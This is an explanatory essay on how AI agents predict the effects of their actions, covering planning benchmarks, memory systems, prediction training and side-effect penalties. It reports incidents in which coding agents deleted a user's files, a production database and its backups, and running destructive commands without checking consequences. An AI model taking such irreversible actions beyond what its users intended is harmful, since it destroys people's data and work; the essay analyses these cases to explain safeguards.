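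In July 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 79.07 out of 100 on the 25 public games without such a program, and 88.49 when it could ask a second agent to build one. The score depends on how many levels the agent completed and how few actions it took. When the system automatically repaired the program after each wrong prediction, the programs reproduced 88% of tested transitions instead of 16%, but the score was 83.07. Each setting ran once, so chance could explain which of the two settings with a program scored higher. Predicting the effects of actions accurately isn't enough to win, however. In one game, the agent's program reproduced the observed moves but had the wrong goal, and the agent took 314 actions without completing a level.

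Lehmann and colleagues later repeated the comparison with four newer models, two from Anthropic (Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2) and two from OpenAI (GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol). Every model averaged at least 98.68 in every setting, with or without a program, so the remaining benefit of a program was fewer actions. Delegating the program to a second agent reduced GPT-6.2 Sol's actions by about 5%, but raised the cost of playing all 25 games from $26 to $91. The two Claude models almost never built a program unless the system forced them to. Agents in the setting without a program could still run Python to study earlier moves, so these scores don't show what the models could do by reasoning in text alone.

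### PDDL as reading matter

A formal description can also help a model that has no solver. Kokel and colleagues gave DeepSeek V3, a 2024 model, the ACPBench Hard questions in three formats.

| Prompt | All applicable actions | Projection, one step | First inapplicable action | Average of eight tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 21% | 76% | 56% | 39% |
| PDDL | 31% | 87% | 55% | 44% |
| Both | 32% | 88% | 61% | 47% |

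(The eight published scores for PDDL alone actually average 45%.) PDDL may have helped because it gave the model more complete information, rather than because of its notation. The English prompts describe the domains loosely, with rules such as "trucks can drive within a city", whereas the PDDL lists every precondition and effect. It also specifies conventions such as whether a held block counts as clear. A researcher could test this by giving the model an English text with exactly the same rules as the PDDL.

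Kokel and colleagues remark that anyone who has the PDDL files might as well run a planner and leave out the language model.

### If the model can plan by itself

In *A Survey on Large Language Models for Automated Planning* (early 2025), Aghzal, Plaku and colleagues concluded that language models were poorly suited to planning alone and that combining them with traditional planners was more promising, mainly because models often failed on long plans. That reason is much weaker now that Gemini 3.1 Pro competes with leading planners. Even DeepSeek v4 Flash planned better directly than with either of the older translation systems in Laule and colleagues' comparison.

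A solver is still the better choice in some cases, such as when problems are large or many plans are needed in the same domain. In the same comparison, step-by-step direct planning failed on every problem with more than 100 objects, whereas PDDLCoder solved the largest one. Another direct method, in which the model checks and revises its own plan, had no such cut-off, but it solved only 74 of the 106 problems. Once a domain file exists, a planner can use it for thousands of deliveries without calling a language model again. A complete planner can also prove that a delivery is impossible, which language models have done badly. A strong model could instead write the plan itself and have a program such as VAL check it for violations of the written rules, but somebody would still have to write those rules.

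A model that plans better still needs a correct description of the task. The models in Corrêa and colleagues' study were given every precondition, so their success shows that a model can replace the solver but doesn't show that it can translate a description correctly. For a warehouse that repeats the same operations every day, it is worth having a person check the translation once and then relying on the solver. For a single errand with unlisted obstacles, a formal translation may make matters worse, because the solver can't use common sense to reject a plan that the rules should have forbidden.

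## What these errors mean for agents that act

A wrong answer about where a parcel is does no harm until someone relies on it. An agent that runs commands or operates devices acts on its own predictions, so a mistaken prediction can affect real files or equipment before anyone reads it. The agent may act on outdated information, for example by treating a file as unlocked after it has been locked again. It may assume an action worked when it didn't. Or the action may work as intended but also have a consequence the agent didn't foresee.

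### Silent errors and permanent ones

Many mistakes are easy to fix because the computer rejects them. A command with a misspelt file name returns an error message, and the agent tries again. A silent error, such as the contaminated cutting board in *SIMMER*, produces no message, so the agent builds further steps on it.

An error that goes unnoticed at first wastes time if somebody can still reverse it. The worst case is an error that could have been stopped but that nobody notices until it is permanent.

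An agent can cause such damage without a harmful aim. It may delete a database because it predicts that the command will remove only some temporary copies. A tester can try to distinguish a bad prediction from a harmful aim by telling the agent what the command will really do. An agent that only predicted badly should then stop. But carrying on doesn't prove a harmful aim, because models sometimes notice a problem and comply anyway, as GLM-5.1 often did with impossible requests in the tests by Wu and colleagues. The cause matters because better predictions make a well-meaning agent safer but would make one with a harmful aim more effective.

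### How Gemini CLI lost a folder of files

On 21 July 2025, product manager Anuraag Gupta was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. WinBuzzer's *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025) retells his analysis of the incident. He asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and move the contents into a new subfolder. The agent correctly replied that it couldn't rename a folder it was inside, and proposed creating a new folder and moving the files there.

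It ran the command to create the folder, which reportedly failed, and then moved the files one by one. According to Gupta, the Windows *move* command renames a file if the destination folder doesn't exist. Moving three files called a, b and c to a missing folder called *new* would have the following result.

| Command | What the agent expected | What happened, in Gupta's account |
|---|---|---|
| Create *new* | An empty folder | No folder |
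| Move a to *new* | a is in the folder | a is now a file called *new* |
| Move b to *new* | a and b are in the folder | b is now called *new* and has overwritten a |
| Move c to *new* | All three are in the folder | c is now called *new* and has overwritten b |

Only the last file remained. When Gupta couldn't find the new folder, he asked the agent to undo its actions, and it tried to recover the files from a folder that had never existed.

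This account gives the best evidence for one error, the agent's assumption that an action had worked. A hidden precondition then turned that error into a loss. A planning simulator would have rejected the moves, but a real computer may run such a command and do something else. Each move succeeded as a renaming, so a success message would not have revealed the problem.

Gupta emphasises that the agent never checked whether the folder existed. This omission is worse because the loss wasn't immediate. The first move only gave file a the wrong name. The loss began with the second move, so listing the folder's contents after either of the first two commands could have prevented it.

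The evidence about this incident is limited. The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* uses words such as "reportedly" and "purported", lists one press report, and links to Gupta's own bug report and transcript. A Hacker News discussion, copied on the site frontpage, quotes the agent's explanation that the command to create the folder "likely failed silently". The agent wrote this afterwards, so the first step in the sequence is partly an inference. The same message mentions that security restrictions kept the agent from searching for the files outside the project folder, though such restrictions also limit the damage an agent can do.

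### A Terraform command and the wrong state file

In *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026), Alexey Grigorev gives a fuller first-hand account of a case from February 2026 and accepts much of the blame. Grigorev, who runs online courses, was moving a website to Amazon's cloud with Anthropic's agent Claude Code. The agent used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources according to a written configuration. Terraform keeps a state file that lists the resources it manages. Its *apply* command creates any resources that are in the configuration but not in the state file, and its *destroy* command deletes the resources listed in the state file.

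The trouble started when Grigorev changed computers and left Terraform's state file on the old one. Without the file, Terraform treated the existing resources as nonexistent, much as STRIPS treats any proposition missing from the state as false. When the agent ran *apply*, Terraform began to create everything again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and cancelled the command, but Terraform had already created some duplicates.

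Grigorev then told the agent to find the duplicates and delete only those. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer and pointed the agent to it so that the agent could compare the two sets of resources. The agent unpacked the folder and, without Grigorev noticing, replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform.

The agent then wrote that it would use *destroy*, because Terraform had created the resources and deleting them through Terraform would be cleaner. Grigorev thought this sounded logical and let it continue. The command deleted the platform's database, network, servers and load balancers, along with the automatic backups. The database held two and a half years of students' work, with 1,943,200 rows in one table alone. Amazon's support staff found a backup that Grigorev could not see and restored it 24 hours later.

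The agent's argument would have been sound before the swap, because with the evening's own state file, *destroy* would have targeted the duplicates. Replacing the file changed nothing in the cloud, but it had the indirect effect of changing what the next *destroy* would delete. The agent either lost track of the swap or didn't work out its consequences. Grigorev's post quotes the agent's reason for using *destroy* but not its reasoning about the state file, so we can't tell which.

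Several other causes had nothing to do with prediction. Claude had advised keeping the new website's setup separate from the course platform, but Grigorev combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. The agent had permission to run destructive commands. Nothing protected the database against deletion, and the automatic backups disappeared with it. If any one of these conditions had been absent, the same wrong prediction would have done much less damage.

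Permissions and backups also played a large part in another loss two months later. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, was using the coding tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the agent deleted the live database and its backups in a single call to Railway, the company's cloud provider, causing a 30-hour outage. The founder, Jeremy Crane, blamed the surrounding systems more than the model, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. Railway asked for no confirmation, it stored the backups on the same volume as the data, and the agent's access token worked on both the test and live systems.

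### Requirements that users don't mention

Incidents like these make the news because the damage is spectacular, so they can't show how often agents overlook a consequence. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tests for such oversights on 205 tasks for an agent that controls an iPhone. Each request sounds simple but comes with requirements the user doesn't state. For example, someone who asks the agent to delete old documents to free up space doesn't want to lose active projects or files that have no backup.

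In one task, the user wants to share a colleague's AirPods, one earbud each, to listen to a podcast. The agent has to connect the AirPods, but several other facts matter as well:

- The sound balance is set far to the right. This setting carries over to the new device, so the person with the left earbud would hear much less.
- Stereo sound would give each listener a different channel, so the agent has to switch to mono.
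- Switching to mono pauses the podcast, so the agent has to start it again.

The first concerns persistence, and the last is an indirect effect. In an example run from Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, the model read the audio settings, fixed both and restarted the podcast.

Most runs missed at least one requirement. GPT-5.2-pro met every requirement in 48.3% of the tasks, GPT-5 in 44.9%, Claude Opus 4.5 in 39.5% and Gemini 3 Pro in 38.5%. The scoring is strict, since a single miss fails the task, and GPT-5.2-pro met 72.7% of the individual requirements. On the 56 tasks that involved a severe and irreversible mistake, such as deleting the only copy of a file, Claude Opus 4.5 did best with 28 (50.0%), one more than GPT-5 and GPT-5.2-pro each managed. That lead is weak evidence that Claude is particularly good at recognising harmful actions.

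These scores don't measure how often agents fail in ordinary use. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter had a language model make each task harder until a strong model failed it, and they kept a task only if at least one leading model failed and at least one passed. Newer models have since replaced all the leading models tested. The agents also couldn't ask the user questions, although asking would often be the sensible response to a request to delete documents.

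Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 runs in which a model met some of the requirements and could have discovered the rest. Some models acted without looking for relevant information, such as a conflicting appointment. Others turned on a feature but missed a setting it depended on, or changed settings without checking whether the change should be temporary. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter call this last failure inadequate state preservation, but it isn't necessarily a failure of persistence as planners use the term. An agent may correctly predict that a phone will stay silent until someone changes the setting, and still not realise that the user wanted silence only during a meeting.

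Claude Opus 4.5 also simulated the phone, so it had to predict the effects of each action, updating the settings that the action changed and keeping all the others the same. Written definitions of what each action changes helped it give consistent results 98.6% of the time when the researchers repeated the same actions.

### What a household robot remembers

The phone tasks are short, and an agent can look up the current settings. A household robot has to remember facts for days, including some that changed when it wasn't in the room. In *WorldLines*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2026) simulated several days of life in a home and asked questions about it. In one example, Bob's coffee timer has a weekend setting of 08:30. Late one evening Bob sets the timer to 04:00 by mistake, and the robot corrects it to 07:00. The question is which time Bob set by mistake and what the robot changed it to.

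Mem0, which stores memories as separate pieces of text, answered 08:30 and 07:00. It had retrieved a real fact about the timer from a different moment. The researchers' own system, ObsMem, answered correctly. It keeps the full history of each fluent alongside its latest value.

All the systems used Gemini 3.5 Flash to write their answers, so the comparison is between ways of storing memories. On 310 questions, GPT-4o gave ObsMem's answers an average score of 0.71 out of 1, against 0.58 for the next best system, A-mem. The older systems usually found the right part of the history but not the right event. A-mem's five retrieved records included at least one relevant session for 84% of the questions, but they covered only 36% of the events needed for the answer. When planning, an agent gets little use from remembering that something happened to the timer if it doesn't know the timer's current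 setting.

ObsMem also records how far the robot should trust each fact. It classifies a fact as

- *fresh* if the robot saw it directly and nothing has happened since that could have changed it,
- *stale* if someone only told the robot about it, or if something has happened that might have changed it,
- *uncertain* if many such things have happened, or somewhat fewer that involved several people,
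- *contradicted* if there is evidence against it.

This is a practical version of weakening the persistence default, but ObsMem's rules use events as the trigger, whereas OSCAR weakens an inference as time passes. Event-based rules suit a laptop on a sofa, which stays there until someone moves it, but not food that spoils or a battery that runs down. The rules also require information about who was near the laptop while the robot was elsewhere. The simulation can supply this, but as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, a real robot would need other systems to provide it.

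The evidence that these labels help is thin. When ObsMem couldn't consult them, its score on questions about changes the robot hadn't yet seen fell from 0.28 to zero, but there were only six such questions. The planning test was also small, with 21 tasks of about eight actions each. ObsMem scored 0.68 and A-mem 0.54. The same researchers designed both the benchmark and the winning system, so it would be useful to test ObsMem on households designed by others.

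### Training agents to predict what happens next

If agents do damage because they predict badly, training them to predict seems an obvious remedy. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, Alibaba, June 2026) describes models trained on more than ten million recorded interactions with terminals, websites, phones and other environments. Given the history of an interaction and the agent's next action, these models predict what the environment will return, such as the text a terminal will display after a command.

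A language model that predicts the effects of actions can serve as a simulator, where an agent can practise without touching a real system. This is useful when the real actions are irreversible. But the simulator needs a detailed account of the starting state. In one experiment, an agent's score on the Tool Decathlon benchmark fell from 32.4 to 31.5 after it trained in simulated tool-use environments without detailed instructions about the environment. With those instructions, its score rose to 36.1.

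The team also tested whether learning to predict makes a model a better agent. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model only to predict the next observation. With no further training, it improved on all seven agent benchmarks. Its success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, rose from 33.3% to 39.6%. Its score on Claw-Eval, which covers everyday digital work, rose from 53.6 to 64.9.

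One task shows how prediction could help. The agent had to set up a mailing list, but the mail server kept rejecting the list's address as unknown. Before the training, the model predicted that changing the delivery route would be enough. After the training, it identified a precondition by predicting that the server would check whether the address existed before looking at the route. It therefore added the address to the known recipients first. Across the Terminal-Bench runs, the share of explicit predictions that were correct rose from 69.9% to 78.3%.

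The Qwen Team regards this as direct evidence that better prediction caused the gains. But prediction and success both improved after the same training, which could have changed other habits too. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (September 2026), Che, Yan and colleagues used controls to test whether better prediction causes such gains. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to predict the next observation in ALFWorld, the simulated household, and gave it a higher reward when its prediction was closer in meaning to a target.

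In the normal condition, the target was the observation the environment returned. In the mismatched condition, it was a real observation from a different point in the data, so the model learned what observations look like but was rewarded for predicting the wrong ones. In a third condition, a coin flip determined the reward. The prompt included a list of possible actions for all results in the table except those in the last column.

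| Training | Correct predictions | Success in one attempt | Solved at least once in 64 attempts | Success in one attempt, no list of actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% | 0.02% |
| True observations | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% | 9.0% |
| Mismatched observations | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% | 14.5% |
| Random rewards | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% | 14.3% |

Training on mismatched observations made the model's predictions much worse than they were before training, yet the model still got 89% of the single-attempt improvement that came from training on true observations. Training with random rewards gave 73% of it. Without a list of actions to choose from, the model trained on true observations did worse than both of these controls. Most of the improvement in this experiment therefore can't have come from learning what actions do.

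Part of the improvement probably came from correcting basic faults. The untrained model failed to carry out an action in 63% of its steps and spent a quarter of its steps repeating the same cycle. After any of the three kinds of training, failed actions fell below 20% and repetition below 4%. The trained models also compared alternatives more often before choosing. It is less clear why random rewards would have these effects, since they contain no information about which behaviour works.

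The results don't show that the Qwen Team's explanation is wrong. Che and colleagues used simpler environments and a much smaller, older model with more basic faults to correct. A stronger agent that rarely repeats itself might benefit mainly from better predictions. But the Qwen Team's comparison can't establish this without a similar control, so the natural next experiment would be to run one on the larger model.

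The choice of measure also matters for safety. Counting a task as solved if one of 64 attempts succeeds makes sense in a simulator that resets after each attempt, but Grigorev had only one production database. Where failures are permanent, the success rate on a single attempt is more relevant, though it doesn't measure what else the agent changed along the way. Neither study tested whether learning to predict reduces damage.

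### Looking instead of predicting

Another response is that an agent needn't predict much, because it can act, look at the result and adjust. If truck 2 is still at A, an agent that checks the truck's location will find it there, even if the agent got the location wrong three steps ago. In the Gemini CLI case, looking at the folder once would have been more reliable than reasoning about whether the command had worked.

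This works if the feedback is prompt and complete, and sometimes it is neither. The bug report *Agent terminal* describes a Cursor agent whose commands returned empty output. Saving the output to a file didn't help, because the agent's file-reading tool couldn't find files that the terminal had just created. In *Incorrect file-creation confirmation when generated CSV was not actually created*, a user of OpenAI's Codex reports that commands returned success codes while the folder listing came back empty or unusable. The agent concluded that the file existed, but the user couldn't find it. These are single users' reports, but any agent may face the same ambiguity, because an empty listing can mean that there are no files or that the listing failed.

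Feedback can also be complete about one thing and miss another, as it was in *SIMMER*. To check a salad for contamination, an agent first has to predict that the cutting board might have contaminated it. The agents in *Implicit Intelligence* could have looked up the facts they missed, but often didn't. An agent can't re-read everything after every step, so even if it relies on looking, it still has to judge what an action might have affected, which is close to the problem Fodor described.

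An agent that looks at the facts also may not use them. In the file-lock experiments, Qwen3-8B had a correct table of the locks but failed to use it.

Checking the result of an irreversible step comes too late to prevent the damage. Grigorev checked the course platform soon after the *destroy* command and found it down. Reading the state file before the command and seeing the live database in it could have helped, but the agent would still have had to infer that *destroy* would delete that database. Someone or something has to predict the result of a permanent action beforehand, and the practical choice is whether to leave this to the model, a program or a person.

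### Dry runs, checks, confirmation and undo

Engineers have four common ways to limit the damage.

| Safeguard | What it can prevent | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Dry run: a program lists the changes without making them | Unforeseen direct effects | Nobody reads the list, or the program's information is wrong |
| Re-reading the state after each step | Further steps that build on a failed action | The step was irreversible, or the tool returns nothing useful |
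| Confirmation before risky steps | Actions that a person recognises as harmful | The person makes the same wrong prediction |
| Undo, including backups | Permanent loss, whatever the cause | The same action destroys the backup, or nobody notices in time |

A dry run replaces the model's prediction with a program's. Terraform's *plan* command does this by comparing the configuration with the state file. In Grigorev's case, a list of resources about to be deleted would have included the production database, because the old state file contained it. The first *plan* that evening ran without the state file, and its far too long list of new resources was the first sign of trouble. Most actions have no such preview, and an email program, for example, can't list what a customer will do after receiving the wrong price.

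How well confirmation works depends on what the person is told. Claude Code has settings that require it to ask before certain actions, but some programmers let it run on its own to save time, as Fortune (2026) reports in its account of Grigorev's loss. Asking might not have prevented that loss. The agent had announced the *destroy* command, and Grigorev allowed it because the stated reason sounded right. He would almost certainly have refused a request that read "this will delete the production database and its backups". But the agent could have written that only if it had predicted the result correctly, so a confirmation message should take its list of consequences from a dry run where possible.

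Undo is the only one of the four that doesn't require anyone to foresee the mistake. It fails if the backup depends on the thing it protects, as Grigorev's and PocketOS's backups did. PocketOS got its data back, and Railway then applied its 48-hour delay on deletions more widely, according to Tom's Hardware. The delay gives users two days to reverse a deletion. Undo features need testing too. In *Antigravity's Python rewrite command emptied dozens of source files*, a forum user called _Z11 reports that the undo function in Google's coding tool Antigravity failed to restore the files, although someone who replied couldn't reproduce the problem. Grigorev's new system restores the latest backup every night and runs a query on it to check that it works.

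Undo also reduces the need for confirmation. Suppose asking a person costs c, and without asking there is a probability p of a loss L that the person would have prevented. Asking is worthwhile if

pL > c.

If one command in 1,000 destroys 100 hours of work, the expected loss is six minutes per command, so spending a minute to ask for confirmation is worth it. If a backup reduces the loss to one hour, the expected loss is less than four seconds per command, and asking every time wastes time. People who have to approve hundreds of harmless commands are also likely to stop reading them. It is better to make most actions reversible and ask for confirmation only for the few that can't be undone.

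This only works if someone knows which actions those are. The agent in the first incident was moving files, which is usually harmless. A rule requiring confirmation for commands such as *delete* would not have covered it.

Grigorev chose the strictest solution for Terraform, which was to stop agents from running its commands. Grigorev now reviews every plan and carries out every destructive action personally. This prevents a repeat of the accident but gives up much of the time the agent saved. It makes sense for infrastructure that rarely changes, but few people would accept it for every file edit.

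### Deciding what should stay unchanged

AI safety researchers study a closely related problem called avoiding side effects. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and others published in 2016, describes a robot that knocks over a vase while moving a box across a room. The robot's goal covers only the box, so the robot isn't penalized for knocking over the vase. The designer could add a rule about the vase, but would also need rules about the carpet, the cat and everything else in the room.

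The frame problem is about which facts an action *will* leave unchanged, while avoiding side effects is about which ones it *should*. A robot could correctly predict that it will break a vase in its path and still have no reason to go around it.

A general solution is to subtract a penalty from the reward for the task:

reward for the task − β × d(s, b).

Here, s is the state the agent brings about, b is a baseline state for comparison, d measures how far s falls short of the baseline, and β sets how much side effects matter. This saves the designer from listing every vase, but b and d still have to be chosen, and the obvious choices go wrong.

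If the baseline for the penalty is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes made by anyone else. An agent that organises a shared folder might reverse its colleagues' edits. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent done nothing, those edits no longer add to the penalty, but the agent may have a reason to undo its own work. For example, an agent rewarded for rescuing a file from a scheduled deletion could collect the reward and then delete the file to reduce the penalty, because the file would have been gone without the agent. In 2018, Victoria Krakovna and others proposed comparing each action only with doing nothing at that step. Once the file is safe, its survival is part of the baseline.

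They also proposed a measure, relative reachability, that gives special weight to irreversible changes. Let R(s, x) be how easily the agent can get from state s to state x, from 0 for impossible to 1 for immediately. With N possible states, the measure is

d(s, b) = (1/N) Σₓ max(R(b, x) − R(s, x), 0).

The quantity d is the average loss of access to other states. Suppose half of all possible states contain a certain file, and the agent can easily reach any of them while the file exists. Deleting the only copy makes that half unreachable, so d is about 1/2. If the agent instead moves the file to another folder, d is close to 0, because the agent can move it back.

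Counting states gives a temporary file and a thesis the same weight, so somebody still has to specify what is valuable. In 2019, Rohin Shah and others suggested inferring some of this from how people have left things. An intact vase in the middle of a busy room suggests that people have avoided breaking it. By the same reasoning, a database that someone backs up every night is probably worth keeping.

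Researchers developed these methods largely in small simulated worlds with known rules, where a program can compute the result of every action. An agent on a real computer has to predict those results itself, and a penalty can't correct a wrong prediction. If an agent expects *destroy* to remove a few duplicates, it will calculate a small penalty and run the command. If it doesn't know that the backups will disappear as well, it will wrongly treat the deletion as reversible.

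Deletion protection avoids this weakness because it doesn't depend on the agent's prediction. Grigorev has now switched it on in Terraform and Amazon's cloud, so a command to delete the database should fail. But the protection, like a frame axiom, covers only what someone thought to list.
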